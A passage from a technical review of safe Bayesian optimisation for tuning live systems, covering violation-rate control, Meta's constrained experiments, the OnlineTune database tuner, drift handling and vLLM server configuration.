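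The building blocks can include steps, so the method, unlike a GP with a smooth kernel, can represent a system that fails abruptly at some threshold. But the user must assume that the real function comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, even after the adjustment to the data. Logs from many similar services might support this assumption. Without them, the user has to choose the building blocks and the distribution of the weights by judgement, and the guarantee depends on that choice. On a Furuta pendulum, the method found a much better controller in 20 trials without breaking any limits.

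### Controlling the rate of violations

Online conformal prediction drops the assumptions about the constraint function but allows some violations. It corrects the confidence bounds after each trial according to whether the trial was safe. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) applied it to safe optimisation in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*.

A simplified version shows how this can work. Let $v_t$ be 1 if trial $t$ broke the limit and 0 if it did not, and let $\alpha$ be the share of violations that the operator will tolerate. After each trial, the multiplier changes by

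$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta\,(v_t - \alpha)$$

where $\eta$ is now the step size. A violation makes the search much more cautious, and each safe trial makes it slightly bolder. Whenever $\beta_t$ is above some maximum $\beta_{\max}$, the next trial uses a configuration already known to be safe.

Under this rule, $\beta$ can never exceed $\beta_{\max} + \eta(1-\alpha)$. Adding up all the changes over $T$ trials therefore gives

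$$\text{number of violations} \le \alpha T + \frac{\beta_{\max} - \beta_1}{\eta} + 1 - \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\eta = 1$, $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_{\max} = 4$, there can be at most 5 violations in 30 trials, or 32 in 300. These limits hold for any constraint function, including one with sudden jumps, and for any GP, however bad. A bad GP only makes the search spend more trials on the known safe configuration. The limits assume that this fallback stays safe and that each trial is correctly judged safe or unsafe. If measurements are noisy, the limits apply to the violations that the operator observes, and the true number may be higher.

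The conformal rule does not enforce a hard constraint, which allows no violations. It only limits their number and adjusts in response to them. In the example, the first three trials could all break the limit before the search returned to the fallback for seven trials. Even with $\alpha$ set to 0, the bound would still allow three violations, and $\beta$ would change only after one had happened. The rule also does not limit how serious a violation is.

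When the limit is on delay, an operator may well prefer a reliable cap on the number of slow trials to a stricter guarantee that depends on an unknown norm. Capping the number of violations is not enough when a single one could seriously hurt someone.

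## Facebook's ranking system: experiments on live traffic

Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, have used Bayesian optimisation on live services since at least 2017. Their methods let individual trials break the limits. One of these services is the News Feed, which ranks the posts each person sees. Its software predicts how likely someone is to click on a post, comment on it and so on, then uses weights and rules to turn the predictions into a score. Engineers tune these weights, among other settings.

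Each trial is an A/B test that gives a new configuration to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who keep the current one. The effects are usually small, and Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017) report in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* that the measurement error in tests of such systems is about as large as the effects. For example, if 10% of users click on something and each group has a million people, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 0.042 percentage points, so an improvement from 10% to 10.05% would be hard to tell from chance.

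Tests are also slow. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2018) say in a company blog post, *Efficient tuning of online systems using Bayesian optimization*, that each may take a week or longer, so engineers often test up to 50 configurations at once. Feng, Daulton and colleagues (2025) say in *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* that many tests at Meta take weeks, which leaves time for only two to four rounds of perhaps 8 to 64 configurations each. This would hold back a method like SafeOpt, whose safe set grows only when results arrive. In three rounds the set could grow only three times, however many configurations each round contained.

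Nearly every change also involves a trade-off. Better images use more data, and a larger cache can make an app faster but less reliable on some phones. Engineers therefore improve one metric while setting limits on several others, and all of these metrics are noisy.

Feng and colleagues point out that an average over millions of people usually changes gradually as a setting changes, and that its error is close to normal. The GP's assumptions about smoothness and noise are therefore more plausible here than for a pendulum that suddenly falls over. But the average can change gradually even when the metric drops sharply for a small group of users.

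### Choosing trials when the best result is uncertain

Expected improvement treats $f^+$, the best value so far, as known exactly, but with measurements this noisy, the highest one is probably due partly to luck. If 31 equally good configurations went through the same test, the one that looked best would appear, on average, about two standard errors better than it really was.

A common remedy is to set $f^+$ to the GP's predicted mean for the best configuration, but this still treats an uncertain value as exact. Letham and colleagues found that the resulting trials often clustered around configurations that already looked good.

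The running example shows how this happens. Suppose that the only trial, at $x = 0.5$, again returned 1.0, but with a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.01. The GP predicts a value of 0.5 at that point, with a standard deviation of 0.71. With $f^+$ set to 0.5, expected improvement is highest near $x = 0.58$, at 0.283. It is almost as high, at 0.282, for repeating the trial at $x = 0.5$, because the formula counts uncertainty about that configuration as a chance that it will improve on its own predicted value.

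Noisy expected improvement averages over the possible true values instead:

$$\text{NEI}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{f_1,\dots,f_t}\big[\,\text{EI}(x \mid f_1,\dots,f_t)\,\big]$$

Here $f_1,\dots,f_t$ are the unknown true values at the tried configurations. The computation has four steps:

1. Draw one possible set of true values from the GP.
2. Treat these values as exact, refit the GP to them and take the best as $f^+$.
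3. Calculate ordinary expected improvement for each candidate.
4. Repeat with other draws and average the results.

In the example, the true value at $x = 0.5$ might be 0.2 in one draw and 1.1 in another. The configuration can't improve on itself in either case, so repeating it scores zero. The new score is highest near $x = 0.92$ (or 0.08), where the first trial gives little information.

The limits enter the calculation twice. In each draw, a tried configuration can supply $f^+$ only if its drawn constraint values meet every limit. As in ordinary constrained optimisation, the method then multiplies expected improvement by the probability that the candidate meets every limit:

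$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j(x) - h_j}{\sigma_j(x)}\right)$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the prediction and standard deviation for constraint $j$ in that draw. (If no tried configuration meets the limits, the method rewards candidates for being likely to meet them, as well as for a good objective.) Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the constraints are independent. With three constraints that each have an 80% chance of holding, the product is 51%, so the candidate keeps about half of its score.

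The same averaging also works for batches. When the optimiser chooses the tenth configuration of a batch, it has no results for the first nine, so it draws possible results for them too. In simulations on four artificial problems, with 50 trials in batches of five, noisy expected improvement found the best configurations on three and tied with another method on the fourth.

### A ranking system and a compiler

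Letham and colleagues describe two uses of the method at Facebook. In the first, they tuned six settings of an indexer, which gathers content from various sources and decides what to pass to a ranking model. They wanted to raise one metric while keeping another above a minimum, but there was a strong trade-off between the two.

The first batch had 31 configurations spread evenly over the allowed range, without regard to the limit. Noisy expected improvement then proposed three more, all near the limit. One of these met the limit, by the model's estimate, and beat both the current configuration and everything in the first batch. The paper gives its results on a relative scale, so the size of the gain is unknown.

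Letham and colleagues' second use of the method was to tune the compiler that translates Facebook's code into machine instructions on its web servers. They adjusted seven settings to reduce processor time without raising peak memory use. They ran 30 evenly spread configurations and then 70 that the method chose. The 83rd saved the most processor time within the memory limit, and its settings became the defaults in the open-source version of the compiler. The median probability of meeting the memory limit rose from 77% in the first 30 trials to 89% in the rest.

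An 11% risk of breaking the limit would be too high for a safe method, but these trials put no users at risk. Facebook's test system replayed a sample of user traffic on isolated machines, where a bad configuration wasted only a few hours of computing. Such replays can measure processor time and memory, but not how people would react to a different ranking of posts.

### Forty live trials and a biased simulator

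Facebook could roughly estimate those reactions with a simulator. It replayed user sessions under new ranking weights, applied the existing prediction models to the posts that would have appeared, and added up the predicted clicks and comments. The simulator could test many more configurations than was possible on live traffic, but its estimates were biased.

Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, combined the two sources in a multi-task GP, which models several related functions together. The covariance between function $d$ at $x$ and function $d'$ at $x'$ is

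$$\text{Cov}[f_d(x), f_{d'}(x')] = B_{d,d'}\,\kappa(x,x')$$

where $\kappa$ is an ordinary kernel and the matrix $B$ expresses how closely the live and simulated results are related. The model learns $B$ from the data. Because both functions share a kernel, the plentiful simulator runs can also help to determine the length-scales. This implies that the simulator's bias is as smooth as the results themselves, which roughly fitted the biases that Letham and Bakshy observed.

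How much a simulator run helps depends on $\rho$, the correlation between live and simulated results. Suppose both functions have a prior variance of 1 and the simulator's noise variance is 0.01. One run at $x$ reduces the variance of the live prediction there from 1 to $1 - \rho^2/1.01$. The standard deviation falls to 0.46 if $\rho^2 = 0.8$, but only to 0.95 if $\rho^2 = 0.09$. Without live trials, no number of simulator runs can reduce the variance below $1 - \rho^2$. Even with $\rho^2 = 0.8$, a safe method with $\beta = 2$ would therefore need a predicted margin of about 0.9 to admit a configuration on simulator evidence alone.

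Letham and Bakshy tested the model on 11 tuning problems with 10 to 20 settings each. Each problem had 20 live trials, 100 simulator runs and nine measured outcomes, for 99 outcomes in all. A GP that used only the live trials usually predicted little better than the average of the results. Adding the simulator runs gave useful predictions for most outcomes.

For one outcome with $\rho^2 = 0.8$, 2 live trials and 90 simulator runs gave a better model than 18 live trials. For another, with $\rho^2 = 0.09$, the simulator helped only once there were at least 5 live trials, and nearly all of its benefit then came from better length-scales. Even where the combined model predicted poorly, it did at least as well as the model without the simulator.

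The simulator was too inaccurate to rely on alone. It generally overestimated the effects of a change, and its errors grew as the results moved further from those of the current configuration. Letham and Bakshy think this is probably because people's time and attention are hard to model. A simulator that exaggerates effects can still rank configurations correctly, but a correct ranking is not enough to tell which ones meet a limit. The simulator also gave different results for the same 100 configurations when run several days apart, so the researchers modelled each batch of runs as a separate function.

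They then used the method to tune 13 settings of the live ranking system, with limits on three outcomes. They started with 20 live trials and 100 simulator runs. In each of two further rounds, they tested 30 promising configurations in the simulator and about ten of those on users. In the first live batch, most configurations broke at least one limit according to the model, and none of the others improved on the manually tuned settings. Configurations in the later batches met the limits more often, and some were clearly better. The search took 40 live trials, and four similar searches with 10 to 20 settings took 40 to 50 each.

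In a recent study of advertising texts, a model trained on past A/B tests was useful for deciding what to test, but not what to deploy. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, used the model to help generate 40 variants of 10 human-written texts, then tested all 50 on users at Meta. The text with the highest predicted score finished 43rd. Still, the model's top 30 included five of the six texts that beat the best human-written one. The best of those six had 45.1% higher engagement than the best human-written text.

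### Effects that change during a test

Meta's *Open-sourcing Ax and botorch* (2019) announced the release of Ax, the company's platform for this kind of experiment. Meta (2025) reports that thousands of its developers use Ax for work that includes tuning live recommendation systems and infrastructure. Ax still uses a GP with a form of expected improvement by default, and engineers use constrained optimisation to raise key metrics without making others worse. Olson, Santorella and colleagues (2025) report in *Ax* that the platform achieves state-of-the-art performance on a wide range of artificial and real problems. Neither of the 2025 accounts claims that every trial meets its limits.

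A configuration's effect can change during a test, for instance because its novelty wears off, a difficulty the early papers largely leave aside. Feng and colleagues describe a test in which the configuration that was best on the first day was no longer the best a week later. A configuration may also meet the limits at first and break them once users have adapted, so a quick check could wrongly count it as safe.

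Their solution is to run long and short tests at the same time on separate groups of users. The long test keeps a fixed set of configurations running for, say, two weeks. A new short test starts every few days, and a multi-task GP uses the results so far to predict which configurations will do best in the long term. The whole search takes as long as one long test. At Meta this cut the duration of experiments by more than 60%. However, the short tests still expose users to configurations whose long-term effects have only been predicted.

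### What protects the users

These methods let trials break the limits, so protection during the search comes mostly from how the company runs its tests, which the published papers describe only in part.

One way to limit harm is to test each configuration on a small group of users. If a configuration makes a metric 5% worse for 1% of users, the average for the whole service falls by only 0.05% during the test. In *MetaStrategy* (2026), which tested a new ranking component without Bayesian optimisation, each group received 1% of a large recommendation service's traffic for seven days, which was still millions of users. Before the test, the researchers checked that the groups were alike by comparing them under the same configuration.

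However, a batch of 20 configurations, each tested on 1% of users, puts a fifth of all users in the experiment. The groups can shrink only so far, because cutting one to a quarter of its size doubles the standard error, which makes it harder to tell whether a configuration has broken a limit. *Model Selection for Production System via Automated Online Experiments*, a Spotify paper (Dai, Chandar and colleagues, 2021), says that only a few models can run in parallel because users are limited and the service can tolerate only a limited loss of quality. Keeping a group small also doesn't protect the people in it, and the group may be too small to reveal a rare harm.

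For the Facebook ranking experiments, the main texts of the 2017 and 2019 papers give neither the share of users in each group nor a rule for stopping a bad configuration early. Engineers could presumably watch the results and end a test, since software decides which configuration each user receives, but the papers give no evidence of how quickly anyone would have noticed a problem. Feng and colleagues say that each test draws a random subset of users and that short tests end after a few days, but this schedule is fixed and doesn't depend on whether a configuration is causing harm.

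The papers cover in more detail how to keep trials close to familiar settings. Every search has a fixed range for each setting, and Letham and Bakshy suggest letting the simulator explore a wider range than the live trials. The method in *BONSAI* (Daulton, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) goes further by returning as many settings as possible to their current values. It takes the candidate with the highest acquisition score and resets its settings one by one, starting with the reset that lowers its score least. It stops when another reset would lose more than a chosen fraction of the candidate's advantage over configurations already tried.

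This is because each changed setting gives engineers more to check, including for problems the model does not cover. But BONSAI counts how many settings change, not how far they move, so it does not replace the step limit used at the proton accelerator. Daulton and colleagues describe it as complementary to safe optimisation.

A test can also move users away from poor configurations while it runs. In the advertising study, Lee and colleagues divided the first batch of traffic equally among the 50 texts, then gave each text a share equal to its estimated probability of being the best. This method responds only to what the test rewards, so an offensive text that attracted many clicks would have gained traffic. The human review before launch was therefore an important safeguard.

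A version can win an adaptive search partly by luck, and deploying it could then harm users outside the experiment. The framework in *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (2025) tests the chosen version again after the search and deploys it only if it beats the current version on every metric. The second test needs more users and more time, but it measures the chosen version on new data that played no part in its selection.

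## Cloud databases: tuning under a changing workload

Facebook's engineers can compare a trial with the current configuration by running both at once on different users. A customer's cloud database runs one configuration at a time, and that configuration affects all the customer's queries. Its settings include how much memory to reserve for cached data and how many queries can run in parallel.

Most automatic tuners copy the database, replay a recorded workload on the copy and try configurations there. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022) object in *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* that the customer must pay for the copy, that cloning takes time and that the recording soon goes out of date. They tested two such tuners on the MySQL database with a fixed workload. Between 50% and 70% of the configurations tried were worse than the default, and two of them hung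 the system by allocating more memory than the machine had. When the researchers then applied the best configurations to a gradually changing workload, these started out better than the default but were worse after 75 minutes.

Their own system, OnlineTune, is designed to tune the working database directly, with a new trial every three minutes.

### No worse than the default

OnlineTune's safety constraint is

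$$f(x_t, c_t) \ge \tau(c_t)$$

where $f$ is the measured performance, such as throughput, and $c_t$ is the context, such as the current mix of queries, which the tuner can't choose. The limit $\tau(c_t)$ is the performance of the default configuration in the same context. As in the original SafeOpt, one measurement is both the objective and the safety constraint.

This differs from a service-level objective, which sets a fixed level of performance. Suppose a company has promised to answer 99% of queries within 500 milliseconds, and the default configuration needs 400 milliseconds to do so at noon and 700 at the evening peak. A configuration that needs 450 milliseconds at noon counts as unsafe because it is slower than the default, even though it meets the objective. At the peak, one that needs 650 milliseconds misses the objective but still counts as safe because it is faster than the default.

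The limit is also hard to measure, because the default isn't running during a trial. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operator can predict the default's performance, for example with a regression model trained on past records, or can take time to observe it. If the prediction is 10% too low, a configuration up to 10% worse than the default can pass as safe. An A/B test avoids this problem because its control group runs the default during the trial.

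### How OnlineTune chooses a trial

1. Describe the current workload and data as a list of numbers, the context.
2. Select the GP that was fitted to earlier trials in similar contexts.
3. Take a small region around the best configuration found so far.
4. Keep the candidates in that region whose lower confidence bound in this context is above $\tau$.
5. Remove those that conflict with a set of database rules.
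6. Run one of the remaining candidates until the three minutes are up, and add the result to the data.

The context includes the rate at which queries arrive and a numerical summary of their text, produced by a neural network. It also includes the database query planner's estimates of how many rows the queries will examine and what share of those rows they will filter out, and whether the queries use an index. It excludes other details of the query plans because these depend on the configuration OnlineTune applied last.

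A contextual GP predicts performance from the configuration and the context together. OnlineTune's kernel adds a similarity between configurations to a similarity between contexts:

$$k\big((x,c),(x',c')\big) = k_X(x,x') + k_C(c,c')$$

A GP with this kernel treats performance as a sum $f(x,c) = a(x) + b(c)$ of two independent functions. A change of workload then raises or lowers every configuration by the same amount. For the default configuration $x_0$, this gives

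$$f(x,c) - f(x_0,c) = a(x) - a(x_0)$$

The context no longer appears, so within a single GP, a configuration that beats the default under one workload must beat it under all of them. Real databases don't behave this way. When Zhang and colleagues tuned only five settings, the best values depended on the mix of reads and writes.

OnlineTune can represent such differences only by grouping past trials with similar contexts and fitting a separate GP to each group. The paper introduces this clustering mainly to save computing time, but safety also depends on it. Removing it reduced performance on both workloads where the researchers tried this.

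OnlineTune's initial safe set contains only the default, and its limit is the default's own performance. The quadrotor researchers set their limit below the starting performance because a safe search would otherwise have nothing new to try. In the running example, if a trial of a default at $x = 0.5$ shows an improvement of 0, the lower bound at $x = 0.55$ is −0.53 with $\beta = 2$, which is below the limit of 0. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how OnlineTune first moves beyond the default.

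OnlineTune's search region initially covers about 5% of each setting's range, then adapts like HdSafeBO's trust region. Sometimes OnlineTune instead searches along a line through the best configuration, as in LineBO.

### Database rules alongside the model

The rules come mostly from MysqlTuner, a script that recommends settings based on the database's statistics. One rule, that the buffers together must not exceed the machine's memory, can be checked without a trial.

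Another of OnlineTune's rules excludes values of MySQL's `thread_concurrency` setting below half the number of virtual processors (apart from 0, presumably). The setting limits how many threads can work at once, but 0, the default, means no limit. A GP models 0 and 1 as giving similar results, so without the rule it would almost certainly predict that 1 is safe because 0 is, even though 1 leaves the database with almost no parallel work.

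Rules can also be wrong and exclude the best configuration. OnlineTune therefore counts how often each rule rejects a configuration that the GP recommends. When the count reaches a threshold, OnlineTune ignores that rule once and tries the configuration. If enough of these trials are safe, it relaxes the rule permanently, for example by widening the permitted range.

The user can set a higher threshold for a more trustworthy rule, but this only delays the trial that tests the rule. For a physical limit such as total memory, the operator should turn relaxation off, because that trial could hang the customer's database.

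OnlineTune usually picks the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound among those that pass both checks. With a fixed probability, it instead picks the most uncertain candidate at the edge of the safe set, which helps the set grow.

### Four hundred trials per workload

Zhang and colleagues tuned 40 MySQL settings that can change without a restart, on a cloud machine with 8 virtual processors and 16 GB of memory. Experienced administrators wrote their default configuration, which reserves 13 GB for the main cache. MySQL's factory default, which reserves 128 MB, would have been much easier to beat.

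| Workload | Main characteristics | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| TPC-C | business transactions, many writes | transaction mix; data grew from 18 to 48 GB |
| Twitter | web requests, uneven access to the data | transaction mix |
| JOB | complex analytical queries | five of the ten queries replaced each time |
| TPC-C and JOB | transactions, then analysis | switched every 100 trials |
| Recorded workload | six hours of real use | 3 to 74 reads per write |

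The comparison included ordinary and constrained Bayesian optimisation, two reinforcement-learning tuners and MysqlTuner used on its own. Each run on the first three workloads lasted 400 trials, or 20 hours. The tuners designed to run on copies of a database made unsafe recommendations in 22.2% to 97.8% of trials and caused several system failures. OnlineTune caused no failures and made 91.0% to 99.5% fewer unsafe recommendations. Over 400 trials, these percentages would correspond to about eight unsafe recommendations from OnlineTune against 89 from another tuner at one extreme, and two against 391 at the other. OnlineTune therefore kept violations rare but did not enforce a hard constraint.

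Over the whole run, including its unsafe trials, OnlineTune performed 16.2% to 21.9% better than the administrators' default. On the recorded workload, it performed 39.4% better. Several early trials on that workload were unsafe, but all of them performed within 10% of the default. Every tuner was tested on the same six hours of queries, so the researchers must have replayed them, and no customers were at risk.

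OnlineTune's large advantage in safety is unsurprising, since none of the competing methods was designed to keep every trial safe. Tests that removed parts of OnlineTune are more informative. Removing the GP's safety check led to many more unsafe trials than removing the rules, which cover only a few kinds of bad configuration. Searching the whole range instead of a small region also led to more unsafe trials, and removing all the safety measures gave the worst results.

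OnlineTune needs far more than 30 trials. On unchanging versions of the three workloads, it took 129 to 176 trials to come within 10% of the estimated best performance. That takes six and a half to nine hours with three-minute trials, but four to six months with one trial a day. Very short trials don't solve this, because performance varied considerably in five-second trials even under a fixed configuration, and OnlineTune made more unsafe recommendations than with one-minute trials.

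### When a safe configuration stops being safe

Safety proofs such as SafeOpt's assume that a configuration's true performance stays the same. If the workload changes, the GP will still use old measurements to certify configurations as safe, even though those measurements may describe conditions that no longer exist.

In *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*, König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) show how this leads to violations. They tuned three settings of a motor-driven rotating axis, with limits on vibration and positioning error. In a simulation, they doubled the axis's moment of inertia after 100 trials and later restored it. Under the heavier load, aggressive settings caused no dangerous vibrations, so the algorithm classified them as safe. When the load became lighter again, it kept using them and broke both limits several times.

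**Adding the context to the model** prevented this. König and colleagues estimated the load from the motor's speed signal and multiplied the kernel for the settings by a kernel for the load, so that a trial under one load has less influence on predictions for a very different load. The method broke no limits in the same simulation, or on the real drive when the researchers added friction by wrapping elastic bands around the axis. Like the quadrotor method for changing speeds, it requires a known safe configuration for every context.

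The context also has to include whatever changes. OnlineTune measures it at the start of each three-minute interval, so it doesn't detect a later change until the next measurement. Other differences may not appear in the context at all. *TUNA* (2025) reports that some database configurations are unstable because small differences between machines can make the query planner choose a slower plan. The configuration that looks best during tuning can then perform much worse once deployed.

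**Giving old data less weight** does not require anyone to identify the cause of a change. For gradual wear, König and colleagues multiply the usual kernel by

$$k_{\text{time}}(t,t') = (1-\epsilon)^{|t-t'|/2}$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times of two trials. In the running example, the trial at $x = 0.5$ returned 1.0, with a noise variance of 0.01. After $n$ further intervals without another measurement, the prediction at the same configuration is

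$$\mu = \frac{(1-\epsilon)^{n/2}}{1.01}, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{(1-\epsilon)^n}{1.01}$$

With the researchers' value of $\epsilon = 0.0001$, this gives:

| Age of the measurement, in trial intervals | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| 2,200 | 0.89 | 0.45 | −0.02 |

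The configuration drops out of the safe set after just over 2,100 intervals. Its untried neighbour at 0.55 drops out after about 1,500. Without new measurements, the safe set therefore shrinks from the edges inwards, and eventually even the starting configuration needs another trial.

The 2,100 intervals last a little over four days at three minutes each, but almost six years at one trial a day, which is far too long for most online services. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.01 reduces the limit to about 21 intervals. The right $\epsilon$ depends on how fast the system changes, which is as hard to know in advance as the length-scale.

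In a simulation by König and colleagues, friction rose steadily by 30% over 300 trials. The algorithm broke no limits in ten runs with the time kernel, but without it began to use settings that were no longer safe. However, the time kernel discounts measurements with age at a fixed rate, whether or not conditions have changed. If the workload changes one interval after a trial, the GP still treats that trial as almost fully reliable.

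**Discarding data after a change** suits abrupt changes better, but it requires detecting them. Zhang and colleagues suggest restarting OnlineTune after events such as a hardware upgrade, unless the context already covers them. The search then returns to the default, and the operator has to make sure that the default is still safe. If a detector needs five bad results to recognise an unannounced change, five unsafe trials will happen before it does.

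Discarding data also loses information that could help if the old conditions return. OnlineTune mostly avoids this by regrouping its trials instead of deleting them. It regularly compares its current groups with a new clustering and refits the GPs if the two differ too much. In the test that alternated between transactions and analysis, the first switch to analysis led to several unsafe trials, with delays slightly above the limit. At the next switch to analysis, OnlineTune reused the GP from the earlier analysis period and found suitable configurations faster.

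For a live service, it makes sense to include measurable conditions such as load in the context, give older data less weight to allow for slow drift, and restart the tuning after known changes such as a new software version.

### Database tuning since 2022

Recent papers on database tuning have used different methods and often had different aims. *A-Tune-Online* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with OnlineTune, remains the closest to it in aim. It presents a tuner for changing workloads that takes service quality into account.

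*Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (2026) presents SysInsight, which uses language-model agents guided by the database's code. The paper measures reliability much as Zhang and colleagues did, by counting configurations worse than the default and adding up performance over the whole run. SysInsight recommended only one worse-than-default configuration on TPC-C and one on another transaction benchmark, the fewest of the methods compared. This is impressive, but a low count on these benchmarks does not guarantee a low count on another database.

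Other work aims mainly to make the search faster. *WAter* (2026) tests configurations on small subsets of the queries and finds near-optimal ones 4.2 times faster on average than earlier tuners. *DOT* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) drops unimportant settings during the search, which avoids a time-consuming warm-up phase.

Failures remain a problem. *AQETuner* (2025), a tuner for analytical queries, reduced query failures by up to 51.2%, so even in the best case almost half remained. *AgenticDB* (2026) criticises earlier tuners for doing too little to check configurations and recover from failures. No independent test of OnlineTune on customers' live databases seems to have been published.

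### Learning from other antennas

A context can also identify the system that a measurement came from, which lets a search use data from similar systems. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) does this for mobile networks, where one trial can take a day. Its method, CoSBO, tunes the tilt or horizontal beamwidth of an antenna while keeping enough users within coverage. The researchers, who work at Ericsson, tested it only in simulation.

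To tune the tilt of a new antenna, CoSBO first needs data on its beamwidth, for example from an earlier safe search. It finds the other antenna whose performance varies most similarly with beamwidth, takes ten predicted results for different tilts from that antenna's GP, and adds them to the new antenna's GP. The context for these predictions is the correlation between the two antennas, while the new antenna's own measurements have a context of 1. The search then continues with the version of SafeOpt that handles several constraints.

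The borrowed data can create separate safe regions from the start, which lets the search reach configurations beyond an unsafe gap. But nobody has tested those configurations on the new antenna, and similar performance on another setting does not ensure they are safe there.

Lowering confidence in borrowed data gives only limited protection. If the context uses the same kernel and length-scale as the antenna settings, an antenna whose correlation with the new one is just 0.15 still has a kernel value of 0.70 with it. Castell Blasco and Bouton suggest requiring a minimum correlation in future.

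The tests covered five artificial city maps at three traffic levels, with ten starting points for each. With well-matched antennas, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven trials sooner than SafeOpt, which could save a week on a live network. The gap between the two methods was much smaller for beamwidth. With poorly matched antennas, CoSBO was about as fast as SafeOpt.

These results concern speed, and the paper doesn't report how many trials broke the coverage limit. The researchers also used the simulator's true minimum and maximum to scale each measurement from 0 to 1. On a live network they would have to estimate both, and an error in the estimates would shift the safety limit.

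## Language-model servers: delay limits and crashes

OnlineTune works on a customer's live database because a copy costs money and its recorded workload soon goes out of date. Researchers who tune language-model servers have mostly used copies instead, trying configurations on separate GPUs with recorded or artificial requests, so a crash wastes a few minutes and affects no users. The tuner still has to learn from failures quickly, because it typically gets only 15 to 30 trials.

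### What the settings do

A server answers each request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token (a word or part of a word). During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. According to Xu and colleagues, who built AIConfigurator, prefill mainly needs computing power, while decoding mainly needs fast memory.

Users notice two delays. The time to first token is how long they wait for an answer to start, and the time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that. A service-level objective (SLO) often caps both. AIConfigurator relates them to throughput, in tokens per second per GPU, by

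$$\text{throughput} = \frac{B\,n}{G\,\big(T_{\text{first}} + (n-1)\,T_{\text{token}}\big)}$$

where $B$ is the number of requests in a batch, $n$ the number of tokens in each answer, $G$ the number of GPUs, and the two delays are in seconds. One configuration in the paper ran batches of 8 on two GPUs, with answers of 500 tokens, 1.02 seconds to the first token and 10.4 milliseconds per token after that. This gives about 321 tokens per second per GPU. Suppose that doubling the batch raised the time per token to 15 milliseconds and changed nothing else. Throughput would rise to 470, but each user would receive tokens about 30% more slowly.

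However, small batches can also make users wait, because new requests have to queue. In the grid searches in *SCOOT* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), minimising either delay always made the other worse.

| Setting in vLLM | Meaning | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| `max-num-seqs` | most requests in a batch | a higher value shortens the queue but slows each token and uses more memory |
| `max-num-batched-tokens` | most tokens processed per step | a higher value speeds up prompts but can delay answers already under way |
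| `gpu-memory-utilization` | share of GPU memory that vLLM may use | a higher value leaves more room for the KV cache, but the server may run out of memory |
| `max-model-len` | longest prompt and answer together | a higher value admits longer requests, which need more cache |
| `enable-prefix-caching` | reuse of results when prompts begin alike | saves work if many requests share an opening |
| `enable-chunked-prefill` | processing long prompts in pieces | keeps one long prompt from holding up everyone else |
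| `enforce-eager` | running without prerecorded sequences of GPU operations | usually slows decoding |

Memory ties several of these settings together. The KV cache of intermediate results has to fit into the space that the model leaves free. Lysenstøen (2026), in *SLO-Guard*, estimates how many tokens it can hold as

$$K = \frac{\alpha\,(uV - F)}{\kappa}$$

where $V$ is the GPU's memory, $u$ the share that vLLM may use, $F$ the size of the model, $\kappa$ the cache needed per token and $\alpha$ a safety factor. Take a GPU with 40 GB, a share of 0.9, a model of 16 GB, 0.125 MB per token and a safety factor of 0.9. The cache then holds 144,000 tokens, enough for 17 requests of 8,192 tokens each or 35 requests of 4,096.

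Few developers adjust more than a handful of these settings. *How Developers Configure LLM Inference* (Zine, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,398 public code repositories, 1,022 of which use vLLM. The typical vLLM configuration sets four options, although vLLM's documentation lists 177. Across the three systems in the study, 79% of options appear in at most a tenth of the repositories that could use them.

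The values are often round numbers. The most common memory share is 0.9, which makes up 22% of the values found, followed by 0.8 and 0.5. The most common context lengths are 4,096, 8,192 and 32,768 tokens. This looks more like habit than careful tuning, though the study covers only what developers wrote in their code, and some developers may have tested their values first. Companies that run large services may also tune more thoroughly than open-source projects. An operator who wants to use the current configuration as the initial safe set shouldn't assume that anyone has checked it against the limits.

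### Why a plain Gaussian process struggles

SCOOT tunes nine vLLM settings, which have over a hundred billion combinations. Two are whole numbers between 64 and 8,192, four are on/off switches, and the other three are the number of GPUs to split the model across, a memory block size of 8, 16 or 32, and a scheduling delay between 0 and 2. A GP works best with continuous inputs, but most of these settings are not continuous.

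If a switch is coded as 0 or 1, the running example's length-scale of 0.2 gives a kernel value of about 0.000004 between its two positions. The GP therefore treats the positions as unrelated and has to learn the effects of all the other settings separately for each one. With a length-scale of 2, the kernel value is 0.88, and the GP's prior implies that the switch probably makes little difference.

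Lysenstøen reports that chunked prefill in vLLM 0.19 matters only when eager mode is off. A GP with one fixed length-scale for the chunked-prefill switch cannot represent both cases.

A crashed trial leaves no measurement. A common remedy is to record a very poor result instead, but this distorts the model. In the running example, suppose that the trial at $x = 0.5$ returned 1.0 and that a second trial, at $x = 0.6$, crashed and was recorded as −5. The GP now predicts −2.0 at $x = 0.55$, even though that configuration may work well. It also continues the steep slope below $x = 0.5$ and predicts 4.9 at $x = 0.4$, far above anything measured.

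### SCOOT: learning which configurations crash

Cheng and colleagues built SCOOT for the Chinese technology company Ant Group, which uses it in production. Cloud providers often stress-test a server with a high rate of requests and promise customers the performance it achieved. SCOOT tunes the server under this test and derives the SLO from the results, whereas the methods so far treat the SLO as a limit on the search. After tuning, SCOOT repeats the test with the requests in different orders and uses the worst result as the SLO.

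The search has five steps:

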